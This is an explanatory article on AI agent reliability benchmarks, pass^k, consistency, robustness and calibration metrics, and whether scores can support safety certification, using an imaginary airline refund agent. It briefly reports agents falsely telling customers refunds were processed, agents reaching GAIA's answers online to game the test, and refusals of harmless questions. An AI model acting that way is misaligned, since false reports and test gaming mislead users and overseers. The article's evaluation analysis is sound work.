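# Reliability benchmarks for AI systems and whether they can support safety certification

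## What reliability, benchmark and certification mean

A reliability benchmark is a standardised test of how dependably an artificial intelligence (AI) system does its job. Most AI benchmarks measure what a system can do at its best, which is often enough when a person checks its work. But companies now also let AI systems move money, change records and answer customers with nobody checking each step. Whoever has to approve such a system wants to know how often it will go wrong and how badly, and would like to learn this from a test score. There is a dispute, drawing on machine learning, statistics and safety engineering, over whether a score is enough for an independent body to certify the system.

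Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the booking, checks the airline's rules, and either issues the refund or explains why it can't. In testing, the agent got 45 of 50 cases right, a score of 90%. The airline now proposes to let it issue refunds without an employee reviewing them first.

The agent is imaginary, but real models get similar scores. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, ran five commercial models through a customer-service test of this kind, and the models scored between 85.6% and 91.4%. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable on its own. If a clerk approves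 each refund, dealing with a wrong one takes the clerk a minute, but if nobody does and a thousand requests come in each day, about a hundred go wrong.

The airline may not hear about many of these failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 393 failed runs on airline tasks by what the agent told the customer at the end. In 45% of them, the agent claimed to have finished the job (for example, that a refund was "processed") when the database held no such change. In 38%, it admitted that it could not help or passed the customer to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani labeled the runs by matching phrases in the closing message, and a hand check of 200 failures from the wider collection agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. At that rate, about 45 of the airline's hundred daily failures would leave a customer believing that their refund is coming.

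### Reliability, capability and safety

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, borrows a very similar definition from an international standard. Quantifying reliability in this sense requires knowing what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face, and under what conditions the figure applies.

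Engineers can write all of that down for a pump, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do so for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result in a forbidden way, customers may ask it anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. So for now reliability has to be defined more loosely, as how dependably a system does what it is meant to do across repetitions and changes of condition. Their study breaks this into measurable parts, such as consistency between runs.

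Capability is what a system can do at its best, whether or not it does so every time. Two refund agents could both score 90% on the same 50 cases. The first handles the same 45 correctly on every attempt and always fails the other five, which all involve bookings paid for with two cards. The airline can send two-card bookings to its staff and let the agent do the rest. The second agent can handle all 50 cases but has a one-in-ten chance of failing each one on any given attempt. It is more capable by this definition but much harder to use, because there is no group of cases the airline can send to staff instead.

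A system with very limited capabilities can be extremely reliable. A nuclear reactor's protection system does almost nothing except trigger a shutdown when conditions warrant one, but it must respond the same way every time. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash can do far more, but it was less reliable when customers gave it bad advice in a test by Wu and colleagues. It originally scored 91.4% across airline, retail and telecom tasks. Its score fell to 67.2% when the simulated customers added mistaken advice, for instance that upgrading to business class would solve the problem. The correct resolution of each task stayed the same, and the customers were instructed to give way if the agent pushed back. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 started slightly lower, at 89.2%, but fell only to 79.2%, so the original scores didn't show which model handled bad advice better.

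Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from accuracy because current agents are not close to always being right. They accept that a system that is always right is automatically consistent, so near that limit developers could reasonably focus on accuracy alone. In *New Paper*, an essay on the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that for high-stakes unattended use the limit begins somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. That range is their judgement, not a measurement, but the refund agent is far below it.

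In the narrow sense that matters for a benchmark, a system is safe if its failures do bounded harm. (NIST uses a broader definition, under which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.) An airline's agent that wrongly refuses one refund in ten gets the same score as one that sends one refund in ten to a stranger's card, but the first does less harm because the airline can pay the annoyed customers later. A system can also be reliable without being safe. For example, an agent may skip the identity check every time a caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller may nearly always be the real passenger, but anyone who guesses a booking reference would also avoid the check.

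The limit on harm can come from outside the AI. If the payment software blocks refunds above $500 unless a supervisor approves them, no unapproved refund can lose more than $500, however the agent behaves. A test of the agent alone will not measure that protection.

### The parts of a benchmark

A model is the trained program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that acts in several steps through tools such as a browser, a database or a code interpreter. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. So "Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4%" is shorthand for the score of that model in a particular scaffold. The same model with the airline's own scaffold and tools is a different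 system and may well score differently.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, rules for running them and a scoring method that together turn a system's behaviour into a number. The imaginary refund test is based on the airline half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at the software company Sierra. Its fictional airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a policy document, and the agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database.

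The set has 50 tasks, each with an instruction for the customer, which the agent never sees, and a record of the database changes a correct agent would make. The instruction specifies who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. Yao and colleagues repeatedly tested and rewrote the instructions until they judged that the policy allowed only one correct outcome. This is slow work, but it lets a computer mark the results.

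The running rules cover how the test proceeds. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and the conversation ends when that model issues a stop signal. A run is one attempt by a system at one task. Language models, including the one playing the customer, usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs at the same task can end differently. Careful testers therefore run each task several times.

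A run scores 1 if it passes two checks and 0 otherwise. The final database must match the correct one exactly, and the agent must have told the customer every fact the task requires. In one retail task, for example, the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 must both appear somewhere in the agent's messages.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be sufficient for real success. An agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses a later version of the airline test, has a language model judge whether the agent followed policy and records the verdict, but gives it zero weight in the score. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. Strictly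 speaking, the refund agent's 90% is therefore the share of cases in which it matched an answer key.

The aggregate score is usually a plain average. If the runs on N tasks score s₁ to s_N, the benchmark score is (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N. This average doesn't show which tasks failed or how. For example, wrongly refusing a refund and sending a refund to a stranger's card both score zero.

### How far to trust 45 out of 50

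The refund agent's true success rate is the share it would get right over an endless supply of cases like those in the test. Fifty cases give an estimate of that rate, which luck can push too high or too low. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds, not the chance that this one range contains the true rate.

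For 45 successes in 50 cases, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives a range of about 79% to 96%. The result is therefore consistent with an agent that gets one refund in five wrong or one in twenty. If the agent had succeeded in 450 of 500 cases, the score would still be 90%, but the range would shrink to about 87% to 92%.

Scores also vary by chance when the same cases are repeated. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, reports three repeats of its airline tasks with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The average was 89.3%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one repeat from the average) of 4.6 percentage points. One repeat could easily score 85% and the next 94% with nothing changed. Statistical methods can separate these sources of variation. NIST demonstrated one on 22 language models and three benchmarks, using a statistical model that also estimates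 how hard each test item is.

The interval is valid only if the fifty cases are a random draw from the requests the agent will meet. If the airline's engineers made up the cases, and real customers are angrier, vaguer or more inventive than the engineers imagined, the success rate in use can lie well outside the interval. Adding another thousand made-up cases would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

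### Certificates, and things that resemble them

ISO describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, sets out the steps. Testing determines some characteristic of the object being assessed. Someone then reviews whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the object fulfils the requirements. The body issues its statement only after that decision. A benchmark run is part of testing, so the review, decision and statement would still have to follow the refund agent's 90% result.

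Certification must also be independent. When a company states that its own product meets a requirement, the standard term is "declaration". A developer that publishes its own benchmark score alongside a promise of quality is making a declaration, not certifying its system.

A leaderboard rank is weaker still, because it contains no requirement. Some system comes first even if every system on the list is bad. The people who maintain a ranking also have few obligations to its readers if it turns out to be wrong. Researchers at Princeton maintain *TAU-bench Airline*, a public ranking of agents on the airline tasks. In December 2025 they removed all the results of one scaffold after finding that its file of worked examples contained cases from the test. They were right to do so, but an airline that had already chosen its agent from those results would have had to notice the change for itself.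 A certification body has procedures for repeating its checks over time, and for suspending a certificate for all or part of its scope or withdrawing it.

An audit gathers information about something and judges it against requirements fixed in advance. It may end in a list of serious faults, and it may or may not lead to a certificate. A licence is permission, usually from a public authority, to do what the law otherwise forbids. A certificate does not itself grant permission, although a law can make a licence depend on one. The same organisation may issue both certificates and licences, because a certification body can be governmental or non-governmental, with or without regulatory authority, under the international definition quoted in *Certification body*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA).

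A usable certificate for the refund agent would have to specify the system, its use, the requirement it meets and the body accountable for the certificate. The description of the system would have to include the versions of the model, scaffold, tools and policy document. The use might be refunds of up to $500 on the airline's own bookings, by text chat in English, with no human review. The requirement might be that no more than one payment in ten thousand goes to the wrong person.

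The requirement is where a certificate can quietly become empty. An independent body could truthfully certify that the agent scored at least 90% on a named benchmark, since the ISO/IEC vocabulary allows a requirement to be any stated need or expectation. Such a certificate would be accurate and would tell the airline almost nothing about whether to let the agent loose on customers. (In some industries a developer must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.)

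Responsibility for a statement of conformity is also separate from responsibility for the refunds. ISO/IEC notes that the statement gives no legal guarantee in itself, and the airline cannot transfer its own duties to the software. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and that Air Canada then argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay damages.

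There is little guidance on how to get from a number to such a statement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". The draft focuses on capability, and Princeton University researchers responded by urging NIST to make reliability a separate objective. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both the testing of agents and the interpretation of results.

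Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) proposes evaluating any claim about an AI system by asking what exactly is claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. For the refund agent, the claim is that it can safely issue an airline's refunds without human supervision, and the test is fifty conversations with a simulated customer. Deciding whether they match requires identifying what would have to be true for the score to justify the certificate.

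## Consistency across repeated runs and reworded tasks

The refund agent's 90% success rate comes from running each of 50 cases once. The airline has to run every case several times to learn whether the agent would get the same 45 right again. Two measures summarize these repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

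Pass@k suits work in which someone can discard failed attempts. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function and tests them all needs only one that works. But an airline customer gets a single conversation, and eight customers with identical bookings should all get the right answer. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k alongside τ-bench to measure how likely an agent is to succeed in all k attempts at the same task.

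### Estimating the two measures

Suppose a tester makes n runs at a task and c of them succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of easy questions from Google, use the standard estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

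If a system succeeds in five of six runs on a task, there are 15 ways to choose four of those runs. Five of these sets contain only successes, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every set contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. The proper estimate needs at least k runs of every task, so five runs are not enough to estimate pass^8 without further assumptions.

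If the refund agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every case, the chance that eight customers with the same case all get the right answer is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

But the agent could also average 90% by always getting 45 cases right and always getting five wrong. Then pass^8 is 0.90, because repeating a case never changes the result. Or the agent might always succeed on 40 cases and have a 50% chance on each run of the other ten, which gives a pass^8 of 0.80. Any mix of cases that averages 90% gives a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90, and the airline can't tell from a single run per case where in that range its agent falls.

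### The Princeton framework

Pass^k falls both when an agent is erratic and when it simply can't do the task. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that would keep those apart. They surveyed fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and arrived at four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency (four metrics): whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
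- Robustness (three): whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when interfaces change, and when the user words the request differently.
- Predictability (three): whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety (two): how often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the breach is.

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still average well.

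They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark was the airline half of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The protocol called for five runs per task. Where a model allowed it, the testers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. Some variation remains even then because of rounding and server load. An agent that needs a higher temperature to perform best may be less consistent than these results suggest.

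Outcome consistency is calculated from p, the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0 if half succeed, and 0.36 if four out of five succeed.

This formula corrects an earlier one. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that any task without a unanimous result used to score zero, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Consistency figures from before the correction are out of date, including the range of 0.31 to 0.77 for the airline tasks in an old copy of Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The team also closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers or learn which test they were taking. Some agents had gone straight to copies of the answers online.

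Under the corrected formula, outcome consistency averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those figures match three runs per task exactly, not five, with 62 successes in 78 runs, 21 tasks ending the same way every time and five giving mixed results. An odd number of runs can't split evenly, so a task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing scores 0.20 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three. The published scores therefore make erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are.

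Agents tend to pick the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. For each pair of runs at a task, Rabanser and colleagues compared how often the agent used each type of action, and then how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence of actions into the other. Agents scored much better on the first comparison than on the second. Costs also varied a good deal between runs, especially on GAIA.

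### Faults, changed interfaces and reworded requests

Each robustness metric is a ratio of two accuracies. The testers first measured accuracy under normal conditions, Acc₀, and then ran the tasks again with one thing changed:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

R_env = min(Acc_changed / Acc₀, 1)

R_prompt = min(Acc_reworded / Acc₀, 1)

The cap at 1 means an agent gets no credit for doing better under the change, which can easily happen by luck with so few tasks.

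To test changed interfaces, the testers altered the format of the data but not its content. For example, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. To test rewording, they had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and missing words but all the original information. In the airline tasks, the simulated customer also wrote later messages in that style.

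Faults and changed interfaces barely affected most models. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for faults, and all 15 scored at least 0.91 for changed interfaces. The fault test was mild, though, because the agent itself would have encountered an error in only about 2% of its tool calls. The test injected an error such as a timeout into 20% of calls, but the published code then retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three retries would fail only about one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

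Rewording had a larger and less even effect, with GAIA scores from 0.66 to 1.00. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows a ratio of 0.872, meaning accuracy fell from 60.3% to about 53% when customers typed carelessly. The newer GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy there. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline setting limits the harm from rewording because even a slightly misread request leads to one of a few valid actions. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake. A developer who tests rewording only in a tightly constrained setting could therefore overestimate how well an agent will handle it elsewhere.

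The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May. It had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the finding may not hold for the current generation.

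### An agent that always fails

An agent that fails every task every time has p = 0 on every task, so its outcome consistency is (0 − 1)² = 1, a perfect score. The table compares this agent with the three versions of the refund agent, using their true odds.

| Imaginary agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 chance on every case | 90% | 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
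| Always right on 40 cases, even odds on 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Always right on 45 cases, always wrong on 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Among real models, too, a higher consistency score doesn't always mean a more dependable model. In Princeton's *Benchmark* results for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, got 12.9% of the tasks right and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 got 62.8% right and scored 0.60.

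This metric depends partly on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of it. An agent with average accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. If the scores are rescaled so that each model's minimum is 0 and a perfect score is 1, they become 0.64 and 0.57, which are close. The minimum also complicates their finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs diverge more. That may be right, but a weak model's frequent failures also raise its minimum score.

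Robustness scores have a similar problem for agents that rarely succeed. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a perfect 1.000 for robustness to rewording, although the model completed only 20.5% of the tasks. The score is based on the ratio of the success rate on reworded tasks to the success rate on the original tasks, so it is undefined for an agent that never succeeds.

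Engineers can still use outcome consistency to tell whether there is a stable pattern to look for. The airline, for example, can send two-card bookings to its staff only if someone has noticed that the agent always fails them. As a threshold for approval, outcome consistency would be useless without a minimum accuracy requirement, whereas pass^k already gives a score of zero to an agent that always fails.

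This also affects how to interpret the slow progress in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy across the 15 models ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is so narrow partly because weak models get credit for failing consistently. This effect can't explain why the newest models made no progress in reliability on GAIA, since their accuracy was well above the level at which it matters.

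Rabanser and colleagues raise and answer the objection that reliability is redundant because a capable enough model will also be reliable. They reply that current agents are far from always being right, and that models will probably continue to fall short of that because developers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using a brainstorming tool doesn't want the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Pushing for consistency during training could also discourage the exploration that leads a model to better strategies. The proposed answer is to let users of the framework reweight or drop any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. That works for a developer studying its own agent, but a certifier would have to fix the weights before the test so that applicants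 couldn't choose the ones that suit their results.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from autumn 2026, on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the results don't depend on a scaffold.

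The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change names, order or layout but test the same skill. The variants may also change the right answer, so they are not pure rewordings like Princeton's. Each model attempted every question six times.

The main score is family pass^4. For each of the four questions in a family, the testers estimate the probability that four runs all succeed. They then multiply the four estimates, so a model must get all 16 answers right. The corresponding upper bound, family pass@4, requires at least one correct answer out of the same 16.

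| Model | Single-run accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

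The gap between ceiling and floor ranges from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, since they solve nearly every task family at least once.

The conclusion is too strong for the leading model. A model reaches the family ceiling if it can answer any one of the four questions, even if it never answers the other three correctly. On single questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are 0.4 points apart, so it gives nearly the same result every time. If its errors fell at random, a 97.8% success rate would produce 16 successes in a row only about 70% of the time, far below the 92.4% it achieved. Most of the families it fails contain a question it consistently gets wrong. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model failed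 in all six runs and half from questions with mixed results.

GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more questions than Astra in at least one of four attempts (pass@4), and slightly fewer in all four (pass^4). The differences are within the margin of error, but they show how the two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders.

These results partly support the objection that capability will make reliability redundant, since Astra's errors have become almost entirely repeatable on this test. But a small change to a question can still turn a reliable success into a reliable failure. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Testing only that family's seed would have missed the problem, however many times the testers repeated it.

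Letting models reason for longer raised reliability scores considerably for some models and almost not at all for others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.1% to 80.5% on family pass^4 between its low and high reasoning settings. Its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from other tasks. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. A reliability score therefore applies only to the setting at which the model was tested, and an operator who lowers that setting to save money can't assume that the model will be as reliable.

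The difference between companies also depends partly on what counts as a failure. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they consider the questions harmless. Without refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. A test of the refund agent would have to count refusals separately from wrong payments.

### How the questions were chosen

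The scores can't serve as failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs, and a variant only if at least one of seven got it wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra erred in 2.2% of runs, but its error rate on everyday questions of the same kind is probably lower. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the question writing had ended, so the selection did not target their errors. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so the selection still raises the newer models' error rates somewhat.

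The way seeds were selected also raises the human score. Four people tried each of 315 seeds, without calculators or other tools, and got 80.3% of the answers right. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four had solved, and removed others for ambiguity or wrong answer keys. Human accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. It could not have been below 75%, because the same four people's answers had determined which seeds were kept. A new group would probably do somewhat worse.

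The benchmark also didn't measure human consistency. Each person tried each seed once and saw none of the variants, so the models' family pass^4 can't be compared with a human figure. If people made independent errors at the rate implied by 90.8%, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time, which would put them between the two weakest models. People's errors are probably not independent, and someone who has understood one question in a family may find the rest easier. But the benchmark gives no evidence that people could meet the standard it sets for the models.

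## Calibration of stated confidence

The airline can learn from repeated runs how often its refund agent fails, but not which of today's refunds to check. If the agent gave a probability that each refund is correct, the airline could have its staff check those with low probabilities. This would work only if the agent tends to give lower probabilities to incorrect refunds than to correct ones.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. For example, if a calibrated agent marks a set of refunds "80% confident", about 80% of them are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates the cases an agent gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

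### Two agents that are right 70% of the time

Suppose agents A and B handle the same 100 refunds and get the same 70 right. A states 70% confidence every time. B states 90% confidence on 70 of the refunds and gets 68 of those right. It states 20% on the other 30 and gets two right.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the cases into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

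ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

N is the number of cases, n_b the number in bin b, ȳ_b the share of those that are right, and c̄_b their average confidence. All of A's cases fall in one bin, where confidence and success rate are both 70%, so its error is 0. B was right on 97.1% of the refunds for which it stated 90% confidence and on 6.7% of those for which it stated 20%, so its error is 0.7 × 0.071 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.09.

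B is worse calibrated but far more useful. If staff take over the 30 refunds where B stated 20% confidence, they catch 28 of its 30 mistakes. A's confidence scores don't help them choose which refunds to check first.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve. For every confidence cutoff, the curve plots the share of successes above the cutoff against the share of failures above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, no better than chance. B's 70 successes and 30 failures make 2,100 pairs, of which 1,904 are in the right order and 192 are tied, so it scores 0.95. Ties matter because models often state the same few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that gives ties no credit, and taken literally it would score A at 0 and B at 0.91.

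The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.047. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use to analyse forecasts by language models:

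Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Murphy's "reliability" is a squared version of calibration error, so a lower value is better. It has little to do with reliability in the engineering sense. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates lie from the overall success rate. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall success rate, so it doesn't depend on stated confidence.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
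|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.09 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Murphy's reliability | 0 | 0.009 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.172 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.047 |

B's calibration error is also easy to fix. If the airline reads "90%" as 97% and "20%" as 7%, the Brier score falls to 0.038. A always gives the same number, so relabelling that number would not give it any resolution.

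The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gets the best expected score. Suppose an agent has a true chance q of being right and reports p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If an agent has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%. The average absolute difference between p and y is not a proper score, because the same agent would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE isn't proper either, since B could reduce its error to zero by ignoring what it can tell about its own mistakes and copying A.

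### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models return an answer with a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number may partly reflect how the request was phrased. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished the task. For refunds, the airline would have to ask before the money was paid, and testing ratings given afterwards doesn't measure how good those earlier ratings would be.

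A second method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a tester with access to these probabilities can read off the probability of the answer. The tester can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of "yes", a measure known as P(True). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that rescaled token probabilities predicted when GPT-4o would decline a multiple-choice question, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors.

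Training can distort a model's confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Training on human or AI preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average and left accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the added overconfidence was a uniform exaggeration that a single scaling factor could undo. The models' confidence still distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as before.

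The third method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the measure of confidence. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes more computation, and a model that repeats the same mistake looks confident. Humanity's First Exam showed that the errors of the best current models are often of this kind. Sampling a refund agent this way would also require trial runs that can't move money.

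Calibration error also depends on how cases are grouped into bins. If a tester put all of B's cases in one bin, the average confidence would be 69% and the success rate 70%, so the error would fall from 0.09 to 0.01 with no change in B's behaviour.

Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent uses five confidence levels from 50% to 90%, with 20 cases at each. Chance alone would give it an average ECE of about 0.08, nearly the same as B's. With 2,000 cases at each level, that would shrink to 0.008. Errors in the answer key also inflate ECE, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, calibration was among the measures that improved most.

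### Results for recent models

*Key Findings*, the Princeton team's summary for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that calibration improved noticeably in recent models and that Anthropic's models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, the web research benchmark, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. The airline result rests on few failures. GPT-5.5 failed only 16 of its 78 runs there, on at most eight different tasks.

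Rising accuracy could account for part of this pattern. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that if a model always states the same confidence q and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). An agent that always states 95% has a calibration error of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80% of the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. The Princeton framework's overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that always claims certainty gets a score equal to its accuracy.

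To control for this, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of open models using three adjustments that equalise accuracy. One gives extra weight to the stronger model's wrong answers until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one adjustment reversed which model had the lower ECE. This is good evidence that raw rankings are fragile, but the adjusted rankings aren't clearly better. For example, reweighting agent A to match a rival with 50% accuracy would give it a calibration error of 0.20, even though its stated confidence exactly matched its actual success rate.

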